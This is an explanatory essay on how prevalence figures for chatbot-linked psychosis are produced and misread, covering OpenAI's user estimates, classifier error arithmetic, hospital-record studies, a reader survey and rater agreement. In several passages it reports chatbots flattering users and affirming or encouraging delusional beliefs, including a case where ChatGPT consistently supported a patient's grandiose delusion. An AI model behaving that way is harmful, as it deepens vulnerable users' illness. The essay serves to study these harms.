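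For psychosis and mania, the criterion is the same in both columns, so dividing one figure by the other gives a rough idea of how concentrated the signals are. If the average user sends 35 messages a week, a flagged user sends about five flagged messages. But 0.01% is heavily rounded and could stand for anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the number of flagged messages could be anywhere from about two to eight.

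OpenAI says in a footnote that the categories overlap, because one person can show signs of both self-harm and emotional reliance. Adding the three user figures gives 0.37%, or 2.96 million of 800 million weekly users. If the overlap were as large as possible, the total would be 1.2 million different people.

A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected in a year. The yearly total would be 560,000 (0.07% of 800 million) if the same people showed signs every week, and about 29 million if they were different people each week. The actual total must be somewhere between, since some episodes last for months and others for days, but OpenAI has not said how many users reappear from one week to the next.

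### Warnings and later figures

OpenAI calls the estimates an initial analysis and warns that they "may change materially" as it refines its taxonomies and methods and as users' behaviour changes. It adds that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. If OpenAI later reports a lower percentage, readers won't know whether a smaller share of users is in crisis unless it also applies the old criteria to the new data. The post doesn't give the week it measured, the number of conversations it examined or a margin of error.

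There is probably no earlier figure to compare with OpenAI's first estimate. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the company's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and were not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. The first estimate therefore can't show whether the problem was growing, and detected cases would inevitably have risen once the search began.

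OpenAI's later publications mostly count other things. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million people a week. Applying the old 0.07% to that audience gives 630,000 people, an increase of 70,000 due entirely to growth in users. OpenAI's May post, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), calls the most serious cases "uncommon" but gives no rate. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reports that in October the company disclosed more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter and promised a first Community Safety Report, on preventing violence, for early 2027. The number of referrals depends on OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police as well as on what users write.

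OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) came out on the same day as the original estimates and is easy to confuse with them. It scores ChatGPT's replies in test conversations where a user may be experiencing isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. The August version of the default model scored 0.273, meaning that an automated grader found about 27% of its replies free of disallowed content. OpenAI built the test around cases that its models were not yet handling well, and it cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, so the score doesn't show that 73% of psychotic users got a harmful reply in August. OpenAI kept this test and the one for emotional reliance when it released the next version of the model. Both measure how the model behaves, and it could score perfectly on them however many users were in crisis.

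### Correcting for errors in detection

Nobody can read the messages of 800 million people, so a figure like 0.07% has to come from an automated classifier, a sample, or both. In its first footnote, OpenAI describes the trade-off between precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity). The company has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

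The same reasoning gives a formula for the rate that a classifier reports. Let *p* be the true share of users who show the signs. Then:

reported rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the true cases that the classifier catches, and the second is the healthy users it flags by mistake. Solving for the true rate gives:

*p* = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

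Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The table applies it to a reported rate of 0.07% among 800 million users, so the classifier flags the same 560,000 people in every row. The error rates are illustrative because OpenAI has published none for this classifier.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Healthy users flagged | True cases flagged | True cases in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.99% | 80,000 | 480,000 | 600,000 |
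| 80% | 99.95% | 400,000 | 160,000 | 200,000 |
| 80% | 99.93% | 560,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 100% | 0 | 560,000 | 1,120,000 |

Specificity matters far more than sensitivity here. Between the first row and the third, it falls by 0.06 percentage points, and the true number of users drops from 600,000 to zero. In the first row, the raw count of 560,000 is close to the true number because missed users and false flags nearly cancel out, even though one in seven flagged users was flagged by mistake.

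If 0.07% is the raw share of users that a classifier flagged, the formula also implies that the classifier's user-level specificity must be at least 99.93%, which is a demanding standard. With a specificity of 99.9%, healthy users alone would produce 800,000 flags a week, more than the whole reported total. The formula would then give a negative number of cases, and at exactly 99.93% it would give zero.

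But OpenAI may have already corrected the 0.07% for false positives and missed cases. It does not say in the post whether it did. If so, applying the formula would correct the same errors twice, and the table would not apply to the published number. Some correction is plausible, since the footnote shows that the company understands the problem.

A company with access to the conversations could make the correction without knowing the specificity. Clinicians would read conversations from a random sample of flagged users and estimate the share of flagged users who are true cases (the positive predictive value). The true rate is the reported rate times that share, divided by the sensitivity. In the table's second row, the clinicians would confirm about 29% of the flagged users, and 560,000 × 0.29 ÷ 0.8 gives about 200,000 again.

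Sensitivity is hard to measure because it requires finding the people the classifier missed. In that same row, it misses 40,000 users out of more than 799 million unflagged ones, so clinicians reviewing unflagged users at random would find one case in about 20,000, which makes random review impractical. A more practical method is to oversample users who came close to being flagged, or whom a second, looser classifier flagged, and then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. This still misses anyone whom neither classifier picks up.

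OpenAI has disclosed more about a different detector, a classifier of child sexual abuse images. The model card that OpenAI (2026) published for it in November has sections on definitions, the make-up of the dataset, precision in online evaluation and known limitations. A similar document for the mental health classifier would answer most of the questions above. The October 2025 post reports how often clinicians agreed with one another about ChatGPT's replies, but not how often they agreed about which users showed signs of psychosis.

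#### What counts as a true case?

Both formulas depend on what counts as a true case, which can be defined in at least two ways. A true case could be a user whose messages a careful clinician would judge to meet OpenAI's written criteria, or a user who is in fact psychotic or manic. The classifier may do well by the first definition and badly by the second.

A man who is certain that his neighbours have bugged his flat, but who uses ChatGPT only for recipes, isn't a case by the first standard, so the classifier is right to ignore him. By the second standard he is a missed case, and even a better classifier wouldn't find him. A novelist who drafts a paranoid monologue in the first person, without saying it is fiction, could be a true case by the first standard and a false alarm by the second.

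The post's example of a delusional conversation is easy to classify by either standard. The user believes that aircraft are hovering over the house, stealing thoughts and inserting new ones, and begs for help. Psychiatrists have long regarded the belief that thoughts are being inserted from outside as a characteristic symptom of psychosis. The English patient's question about whether he had "completed life" is much harder to classify without knowing that he had barely slept for six nights.

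OpenAI's wording, "possible signs", fits the first standard. Under that standard, 0.07% could be accurate and still be a poor measure of how many people are ill.

### From messages to users

A classifier that checks messages one at a time has many chances to misclassify the same person. Suppose its specificity is 99.999%, meaning it wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, and a user counts as a case after one flagged message. A healthy user who sends 100 messages in a week then has about a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged (1 − 0.99999^100). If 800 million healthy users each sent that many messages, the classifier would wrongly count about 800,000 of them as cases, well above the 560,000 in OpenAI's estimate.

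This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but they would cluster. A novelist might set off the classifier with every page of a chapter, which would produce dozens of wrongly flagged messages but only one wrongly flagged user. If the classifier were wrong about every message from some people and none from others, the same error rate would flag 0.001% of healthy users, or 8,000 people. The real number would fall between 8,000 and 800,000. To narrow that range, OpenAI would have to measure errors by user rather than by message.

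A classifier can have a low error rate for messages but a high one for users. Suppose that every user sends 50 messages a week, for a total of 40 billion, and that the classifier flags 0.01% of them, which matches OpenAI's message figure. That is 4 million flagged messages. With a specificity of 99.999% and independent errors, 400,000 of those are mistakes, so nine in ten flagged messages are correct. But the mistakes fall on about 400,000 different people, with one false flag each. If 560,000 users are flagged, only 160,000 of them are true cases, and they account for the other 3.6 million messages. More than 70% of the users in the headline figure would then be there by mistake, even though the classifier would seem accurate to an engineer who checked a sample of messages.

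Heavy users are more likely to be falsely flagged. If errors are independent, someone who sends ten messages a week has a 0.01% chance of a false flag, and someone who sends 1,000 has about a 1% chance. Use varies a great deal from person to person. OpenAI says that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that less than 2% of them interact with it for over three hours straight (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). Even if every flag were a random error, a researcher who compared flagged users with everyone else would find that the flagged users chat far more, which would look like evidence that long sessions cause psychosis.

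Sensitivity also increases as a user sends more messages, which works in the company's favour. If the classifier catches 30% of the messages that show signs, a person who sends ten such messages has a 97% chance of being flagged at least once. Counting users rather than messages therefore raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

One remedy is to require two flagged messages. In the example with 100 messages and independent errors, this reduces the number of healthy users flagged from 800,000 to about 400. But the rule misses anyone who shows a sign once and then stops, and it doesn't solve the problem of the novelist. OpenAI's post doesn't give the rule for counting users from flagged messages. For suicide, it refers to users who "have conversations" with explicit indicators, which suggests the company may judge whole conversations instead.

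Judging a whole conversation avoids some of this arithmetic and can catch warning signs that no single message shows. In its May 2026 post, OpenAI explains that a request can look ordinary by itself but worrying in light of earlier ones, sometimes from a different conversation, so ChatGPT now keeps short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs for a limited time. The work so far covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. If OpenAI extended this approach to psychosis and used it for counting as well as replying, the measured rate could rise even if the users hadn't changed.

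### How news reports changed the estimate

OpenAI published only percentages. The figure of 560,000 comes from multiplying 0.07% by the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had reported separately, as Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics notes. The multiplication is correct, but it makes a tentative rate look like a count of people. The result was also soon attributed to OpenAI. City AM's *ChatGPT: OpenAI’s safety upgrade offers an illusion of care* presents "roughly 560,000 people weekly" as part of the company's estimate, and the Australian Psychological Society puts the 560,000 in brackets in a sentence about what OpenAI found. Both keep the word "possible", though the Society describes one million users as "in mental distress" in its headline.

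Other articles dropped the word "possible". Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that 0.07% of users "show signs of psychosis or mania". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges* describes these users as showing signs of actual emergencies. It then adds up all three of OpenAI's categories to reach "nearly three million people", a total that is correct only if nobody falls into more than one category.

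The Decoder went further and wrote that about 560,000 people "could show psychotic symptoms" every week. The word "could" hedges the claim, and the article mentions that the numbers are rough and the categories overlap. But the sentence omits mania and describes signs in a message as symptoms in a person.

News outlets misreported the suicide figures more seriously. OpenAI described explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning, but City AM reported "routine suicidal thoughts", which implies something both milder and more frequent. Arise News merged two categories in its headline, reporting that 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal thoughts, when the suicide estimate alone is twice that.

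The last step, from psychotic symptoms to "AI psychosis", requires that the chatbot caused the symptoms or is at least connected with them. Arise News added such a link when it described hundreds of thousands of people "potentially experiencing distress through interactions with the AI model". But OpenAI had estimated how many people show distress in their messages, and many of them may have been unwell before they opened the app.

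Even when the estimate is worded accurately, the context in which it appears can suggest a link between the symptoms and chatbot use. Raicu keeps the words "possible signs" when quoting the 0.07% estimate, but the quotation appears in an essay about "chatbot psychosis". Shah and Morrin cite the 560,000 in a case report about a man whose delusions a chatbot had affirmed. Readers who see the number there will naturally take it as the number of people who may have "AI psychosis". That would be right only if the symptoms of all 560,000 had begun or worsened in connection with chatbot use, and OpenAI's post has no data on when anyone's symptoms began.

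## How many cases do clinical records and surveys find?

Unlike OpenAI's weekly estimate, a hospital record usually includes a diagnosis by someone who examined the patient and some account of when the illness began. But it often doesn't mention chatbots. Researchers at two hospital systems, in Tennessee and Denmark, have searched psychiatric notes for such mentions, and a blogger has asked his readers how many people they know with "AI psychosis".

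### The Vanderbilt study

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville had been seeing more patients with delusions about AI, and they turned to the hospital's records to find out how common the problem was. In *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, Bergson and colleagues (2026) searched the notes for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI". They discarded records that weren't about AI or whose primary diagnosis did not include psychosis. Three raters then read the remaining notes and decided which patients had AI psychosis. The study came out as a preprint in June 2026 and in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October.

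The records covered more than 578,000 encounters between December 2022 and April 2026, according to Лищук (2026), in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, a Russian news report on the study. Only 187 of these encounters, involving 73 patients, met the criteria. The raters divided the patients into three groups:

- 28 had "AI psychosis", because using a chatbot had apparently brought on their symptoms or made them worse.
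- 17 had used a chatbot neutrally, for example to find recipes.
- 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes didn't document any chatbot use.

*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that the hospital gave mental health care to 215,712 people in that period. The 28 cases are 0.013% of those patients, or about one in 7,700.

With so few cases, a hospital with the same underlying rate could easily have found anywhere from 19 to 40 by chance. Vanderbilt may also not be typical, because its clinicians went looking after noticing a rise, and hospitals where clinicians notice a rise probably have more cases than others.

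### The same patients under other rules

For each of the 28 patients, the raters also assigned the chatbot one of the four roles described earlier. It was an amplifier for 18 patients, the object of the delusion for six and a catalyst for three. Лищук's article lists the chatbot as a co-author for the remaining patient, while Lee's (2026) Korean blog post, *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, leaves that patient unclassified.

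Counting only the three catalyst cases gives a rate of 0.0014%, or one patient in 72,000. Counting both the 28 patients with "AI psychosis" and the 28 with AI-themed delusions gives 56 cases and a rate of 0.026%, or one in 3,900. The highest count is almost 19 times the lowest, though both come from the same notes and the same raters.

The catalyst count is the less reliable of the two. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, so the chatbot had some other role in at least 14 first-episode cases, presumably because the notes described odd ideas that came before the chatbot made things worse. To tell whether the chatbot was a catalyst or an amplifier in a first episode, a rater has to work out when the odd ideas began, using notes by a doctor who may have met the patient weeks later. A researcher who instead counted every first episode as a new illness would report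 17 cases rather than three.

The wider count has a different weakness. Suppose a man believes that ChatGPT is sending him coded orders. He can count as a case of AI psychosis with the chatbot as the object if his doctor wrote that he talks to it every night, but he goes into the comparison group if the doctor recorded only the belief. Some of the 28 people in that group may therefore be cases with incomplete notes, while others may never have used a chatbot, since people can have delusions about AI without using it. The figure of 56 is best read as an upper limit for these 73 patients, not as an estimate.

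The restriction to psychosis also excludes people before any rater sees their notes. Aquilina's 13-year-old patient, whose final diagnosis was bipolar affective disorder, would have passed the filter only if her primary diagnosis also included psychotic symptoms.

### Changing the denominator

Most of the 215,712 patients presumably came for problems other than psychosis, such as depression or anxiety, and could not become cases unless they also became psychotic. Patients who never used a chatbot could not become cases either. Leaving out either group or both raises the rate without changing the number of cases.

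The next table divides the same 28 cases by several denominators. For illustration, it assumes that one patient in ten had a psychotic disorder and one in four used chatbots. The second assumption is at the low end of the survey results collected in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a German study of people seeking psychotherapy. In those surveys, roughly 25% to 50% of respondents used chatbots for their mental health, but the samples came from the general public or from people who already used chatbots. There are almost no estimates for psychiatric patients.

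| Denominator | Patients | 28 cases as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All mental health patients | 215,712 | 0.013% |
| Patients who use chatbots (assumed) | 53,928 | 0.05% |
| Patients with psychosis (assumed) | 21,571 | 0.13% |
| Patients with psychosis who use chatbots (assumed) | 5,393 | 0.5% |
| Patients with psychosis whose notes document chatbot use | 45 | 62% |

A psychiatrist deciding how much to worry about a psychotic patient's chatbot use needs an estimate like the 0.5%, which is 40 times the published rate. That estimate depends on two guesses, and the second also assumes that psychotic patients use chatbots as often as other patients do.

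The 62% can be calculated without guessing, because the raters found 45 patients with documented chatbot use (28 harmful and 17 neutral). It is still the most misleading number in the table, because doctors are much more likely to record chatbot use that seems to have done harm than everyday use such as asking for a recipe. The 45 are therefore a poor sample of psychotic patients who use chatbots.

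Rates are also high in other clinical settings, for similar reasons. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health) mentions a forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento who in one year evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges. For two of them, chatbot use had intensified their delusions before the crimes. That is about 7%, but courts had selected this group for violence and possible mental illness.

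### First episodes and the months after GPT-4o

Among the patients with AI psychosis, 61% were in their first episode, compared with 18% of the neutral users and 29% of the patients with AI-themed delusions. Julia Sheffield, one of the study's investigators, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, which makes them vulnerable to a chatbot that offers answers.

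Lee also raises the possibility that first-episode patients have longer initial interviews, so their doctors are more likely to record chatbot use. This alone could produce the result. For example, 40 of 100 true cases might be first episodes. If doctors note the chatbot in half of those but only a fifth of the later episodes, the records will contain 20 first episodes and 12 later ones, so 63% of recorded cases will be first episodes.

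But longer interviews should also turn up more neutral use, and only three of the 17 neutral users were in a first episode. This counts against Lee's explanation but doesn't rule it out, because doctors look for what triggered a new illness and may record chatbot use only if it seems relevant. The groups are also very small.

The timing of the cases is just as hard to interpret. Twenty-four of the 28 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, a model known for sycophancy (agreeing with users and flattering them). The rate rose from between two and three cases a year before the release to about 12 a year afterwards. This could mean that a more sycophantic model did more harm, but it could also reflect growth in chatbot use and the press coverage of 2025, which gave doctors a reason to ask patients about chatbots. Separating these explanations would require knowing how many patients used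 each model and how many doctors asked.

### The Danish study

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard counted a wider range of harms in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*. They looked for any sign in patients' notes that a chatbot might have damaged the patient's mental health, with or without psychosis. The records came from the public psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million residents.

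Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, describes the search, which covered more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings such as "ChatGBT", which they got by asking ChatGPT how people usually mistype its name. They found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

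They judged that 38 patients had suffered potentially harmful consequences. Delusions had worsened in 11 of them. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders, in which patients used the chatbot to fixate on calories. Mania had worsened in a few patients, and some patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder used a chatbot compulsively to relieve intrusive thoughts. The same notes described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

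The category that covers the group of six is loose. It includes patients whose suicidal thoughts appeared to get worse, which is a harm outcome, and patients who had asked a chatbot about ways to injure themselves, which is a user signal. A patient who asked about self-injury counts as a case even if the chatbot refused to answer and suggested a crisis line.

The 38 patients together make up 0.07% of the total. This matches OpenAI's weekly figure only by coincidence, because the Danish figure covers psychiatric patients over nearly three years and includes eating disorders.

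The 11 patients with worsened delusions are closer to what the Vanderbilt raters counted. They make up 0.02% of patients, compared with 0.013% at Vanderbilt. The two rates agree reasonably well for such small counts, but the searches differed. The Danish search would have missed a note that mentioned only "AI" or a rival chatbot's name. At Vanderbilt, "ChatGPT" was the matching keyword for just over half of the patients with AI psychosis, so the Danish search terms might have missed some of the others.

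Østergaard, who led the Danish study, has since described a single case in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026). A man in his twenties began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis. Within eight weeks he believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently supported the belief. He had no personal or family history of mental illness and no history of drug use. Seven months after leaving hospital, he was well and working full-time.

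The student would count as a case even under a definition limited to catalyst cases. But a study of psychiatric records would not have included him in its denominator until he fell ill, nor would it have included the many other students who used ChatGPT for a thesis without becoming manic. Even a careful search of these records therefore can't establish the risk for people with no psychiatric history.

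### What doctors don't write down

Both studies almost certainly miss cases. A patient harmed by a chatbot is counted only if he comes to the hospital, the chatbot comes up in conversation, the doctor records it using a word the search includes, and a rater judges from the note that the chatbot did harm. Epidemiologists call this undercounting under-ascertainment.

Suppose the chatbot comes up in conversation with 30% of affected patients, and doctors record it in searchable words for 70% of those. The notes would then identify only 21% of the cases that reach the hospital. Vanderbilt's 28 patients would represent about 133, and the rate would be 0.06% instead of 0.013%. The 30% and 70% are invented, and nobody has measured the real percentages.

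The Danish notes give some idea of how large the gap could be. Doctors there did not routinely ask about chatbots, and only 126 of nearly 54,000 patients had a note that mentioned one. Even if just one patient in 20 had used a chatbot during those three years, the notes would have recorded fewer than 5% of users. Doctors probably record harmful use more often than harmless use, so the notes should miss a smaller share of cases than of users. Østergaard calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg" in *New research*, Aarhus University's statement on the study.

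He also thinks that part of the rise in such notes over time reflects greater awareness among the staff who write them. In University of Michigan Health's *AI and psychosis*, a psychiatrist said he had not yet treated a patient whose psychosis was triggered by a chatbot, but he had started asking his psychosis patients about their chatbot use. Any cases he finds now won't necessarily be new.

Asking patients whether they use chatbots does not always reveal how they use them. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots alongside their doctors, points out that some patients disclose the use but not what they told the chatbot. A patient might say that he uses ChatGPT for recipes but not that he spends three hours a night discussing his divine mission with it. A rater who saw only the doctor's note would class him as a neutral user.

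The number of cases found may depend on who is looking. Becker's Behavioral Health reports that one Vanderbilt psychologist had seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after sustained conversations with AI. That is a quarter of the number Bergson and colleagues found in the whole hospital over more than three years. This psychologist may work in a clinic that sees more of these patients. If not, colleagues have probably been seeing similar patients without noticing or recording their chatbot use.

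Notes can also produce false cases. A doctor who has read about AI psychosis may write that a chatbot made a patient worse when the real cause was that he had stopped taking his medication. The undercount is probably the larger error, since the Danish notes so rarely mention chatbots, but neither study compared the two errors.

Chat logs would be better evidence than clinical notes. The psychiatrist Karthik Sarma says in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that his group is inviting patients at the university's clinics to send in their chatbot conversations, which the researchers will compare with what they know about each patient's mental health. Only patients who agree will be included, and someone who thinks the chatbot is a secret ally may well refuse. The group is also developing a questionnaire on problematic chatbot use.

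### Asking people about their friends

A survey can reach people who never see a psychiatrist. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander surveyed readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and published the results there as *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. He did not tell readers the subject before they agreed to take part, so that people with a story to tell would not be more likely to answer. The main question was whether they, their family, their co-workers or any of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis.

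He received 4,156 responses, and 1.7% said yes. Some knew of more than one case, which brought the total to 77. Alexander assumed that each respondent had 50 relatives and co-workers in addition to the 100 friends. The calculation was then:

77 ÷ (4,156 × 150) = 77 ÷ 623,400 ≈ 1 in 8,000

He treated this as a yearly incidence, because chatbots had been popular for about a year, and rounded it to 1 in 10,000, his loose estimate.

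For the strict one, he read the respondents' descriptions, of which 66 were clear enough to classify. Six people did not seem psychotic at all (some treated a chatbot as a romantic partner). He sorted the remaining 60 as follows:

| What the respondent described | People |
|---|---|
| A psychotic or bipolar illness diagnosed before the chatbot use | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but a major risk factor such as drug use | 19 |
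| No known risk factor, and odd ideas but not clear psychosis | 16 |
| No known risk factor, and apparently full psychosis | 6 |

Only the last six of the 60 meet his strict definition, so he divided the loose estimate by ten and got 1 in 100,000 a year.

Alexander tested the method by also asking respondents how many people close to them were identical twins or were named Michael. The answers implied that 0.3% were twins (the true figure is 0.4%) and 1.2% were Michaels (1.3% in the United States). This is decent evidence that 150 is about the right number of close people per respondent, but not that respondents can detect psychosis. Most people know whether a friend is named Michael, but a friend who believes that a chatbot has chosen him may not mention it.

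Errors in the other direction could be just as large. If 1% of the respondents said yes by mistake or as a joke, they would account for about 42 of the 77 cases. The 66 clear descriptions make that unlikely, though the people who wrote them were mostly judging someone else's mental health. For the strict estimate, Alexander counted a risk factor only when a respondent mentioned one, so some of the six may have had a family history of schizophrenia that their friends didn't know about.

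Alexander's blog readers also differ from the general public. He notes that they are keener on AI and unusual ideas, which might raise the rate, and richer and better educated, which might lower it. He offers the result only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, made when he knew of no other attempt, and it is reasonable for that purpose.

His 1 in 8,000 is close to Vanderbilt's 1 in 7,700, but Vanderbilt's figure covers more than three years. Spread evenly over that time, it comes to about 1 in 26,000 a year. That would give the friends and relatives of blog readers three times the risk of psychiatric patients, which can't be right. Part of the gap comes from Alexander's looser definition, but removing everyone who wasn't clearly psychotic still leaves a rate of about 1 in 12,000. Another part comes from patient turnover, since few of Vanderbilt's patients can have been in its care for the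 whole period. The rest must come from cases missing from the notes, exaggeration by the respondents, or both.

### The results side by side

| What counts as a case | Cases | Denominator | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt: chatbot as catalyst only | 3 | 215,712 mental health patients | December 2022 to April 2026 | 0.0014% |
| Vanderbilt: "AI psychosis", all roles | 28 | The same | The same | 0.013% |
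| Vanderbilt: the same, plus AI-themed delusions | 56 | The same | The same | 0.026% |
| Denmark: worsened delusions | 11 | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | September 2022 to June 2025 | 0.02% |
| Denmark: any potential harm to mental health | 38 | The same | The same | 0.07% |
| Reader survey: loose definition | 77 | About 623,400 close contacts, assumed | About one year, assumed | 0.01% a year |
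| Reader survey: strict definition | 6 of 60 classified | The same | The same | 0.001% a year |

The mean of the seven results is 0.02%, which doesn't describe any actual population. It mixes psychiatric patients with blog readers' friends, and yearly rates with totals for about three years. It also counts some people more than once, since the same three catalyst cases appear in all three Vanderbilt rows and the same 11 patients with delusions appear in both Danish rows. Adding more studies of hospital notes would not correct the undercount, because they would all miss cases too.

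The Danish count of worsened delusions and Vanderbilt's count of AI psychosis are the closest to being comparable. To combine them properly, researchers would have to search both sets of records for the same words over the same months, and have raters judge all the notes by one written rule. They would also need to know how often doctors at each site ask about chatbots, because a hospital where every doctor asks could report several times as many cases as one where none do, even if their patients were equally ill.

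## Do raters agree on what is a case?

A shared written definition makes counts comparable only if raters apply it the same way. Suppose two trained raters use the same definition to review the same 1,000 reports, and one counts 80 cases while the other counts 120. Their totals differ only because they applied the definition differently. Raters can also reach the same total while disagreeing about which reports are cases. If each counts 100 cases but only 50 are on both lists, the prevalence estimates match, but a study of what the cases have in common could reach different conclusions depending on which list it used.

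The simplest check is the share of reports on which two raters agree. This is misleading for rare events, because raters who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time whatever they are reading. Two raters who each marked 5% of reports at random would agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²). Kappa removes this agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

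Chance agreement is calculated from how often each rater uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. On one widely used scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", though these cut-offs are only a convention.

### 185 accounts from a support group

The Human Line Project, a support group for people who say that chatbots have harmed them or someone close to them, collected accounts through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 of them, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Because people chose to send in their stories, the sample can't show how common these harms are, but it is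 a good test of whether clinicians can agree on what a story describes.

Two raters with clinical experience coded each account, marking every item as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. Their agreement varied a great deal from item to item before a third rater settled the disagreements. The counts include only items marked "present". The chance column below comes from rearranging the formula for kappa.

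| Item | Final count | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 4 | 99.5% | 93% | 0.92 |
| Admitted to hospital | 39 | 89.2% | 58% | 0.74 |
| Delusions | 102 | 70.8% | 39% | 0.52 |
| Chatbot validated the beliefs | 59 | 73.5% | 45% | 0.52 |
| First presentation of a new mental illness | 83 | 74.1% | 60% | 0.35 |
| Harm to others | 5 | 93.5% | 91% | 0.27 |

Harm to others has the second-highest raw agreement in the table and the lowest kappa. The raters agreed on 93.5% of accounts, but they would have agreed on about 91.1% by chance. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved, which here is (0.935 − 0.911) ÷ (1 − 0.911), or 0.27.

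Self-harm was just as rare as harm to others, but its kappa was 0.92, so rarity doesn't explain the lower agreement on harm to others. The raters disagreed on one account of self-harm and on 12 accounts of harm to others, more than twice the number finally counted. Some of the 12 may have been disagreements between "not mentioned" and "explicitly absent", which wouldn't affect the total. Self-harm is a fairly definite act, whereas "harm to others" could mean a punch, a threat or a frightened child, and raters probably differed on which of these to include.

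For delusions, chance agreement is below 50% because the raters had four answers to choose from. Some of their 54 disagreements were probably between "present" and "possibly mentioned", which is milder than a disagreement between yes and no. Even these affected the total, since only "present" counted. A third rater settled all 54, giving a total of 102, so someone stricter or more lenient could have produced a noticeably different number. Morrin and colleagues suggest that the accounts were too brief and often didn't describe how firmly the person held the belief or whether they had tested it against reality, both of which matter for telling a delusion from a mistake.

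To record a "first presentation of a new mental illness", a rater has to decide that the person was ill and that they had not been ill before. Whether a chatbot counts as a catalyst depends on the same judgement, so a kappa of 0.35 is another reason not to put much weight on Vanderbilt's three catalyst cases.

Raters agreed much more on hospital admission, at 0.74, because they only have to find a statement that it happened. Two teams counting admissions in the same accounts would therefore get similar totals. Admission is not necessarily the best measure of harm, though, because it misses everyone who was badly affected but never admitted.

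The paper describes agreement as moderate to high, with kappas from 0.44 to 0.80 for symptoms, belief themes and the chatbot's behaviour. The kappas for harm to others, a new illness and recovery (0.35) are outside that range.

Raters disagree more when a definition combines several criteria. The narrowest definitions of AI-associated delusions require both a delusion and a chatbot that helped build it. If disagreements about delusions were unrelated to disagreements about validation, the raters would have agreed on both for only about 52% of accounts (0.708 × 0.735). The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because an account that is unclear on one point is likely to be unclear on the other.

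### The person or the relative

The count also depends on whether the person affected or someone else gives the account. The first-hand and second-hand accounts describe different people, but the gaps between them are too large and too uneven for differences between the patients to explain them fully.

| Coded as present | First-hand accounts | Second-hand accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |
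| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| First presentation of a new illness | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

Someone who has lost insight doesn't recognize the belief as a delusion, and may instead describe a discovery or a persecution. Morrin and colleagues give this as one explanation and add that relatives may write in about more severe or conspicuous cases. Rates of hospital admission were nearly equal, which is some evidence against a large difference in severity.

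Some of the gaps come from the forms. The second-hand form had a question about isolation, and its list of harms to tick included "Isolation", "Psychosis" and "Delusions". It had no question about earlier diagnoses, which explains most of the drop from 54.7% to 8.9%. This omission may also have inflated the number of "new" illnesses, because a rater who reads nothing about an earlier illness can easily conclude there wasn't one. Relatives also rarely see the conversation, so they can report that a man stopped talking to his friends but not that a chatbot told him to.

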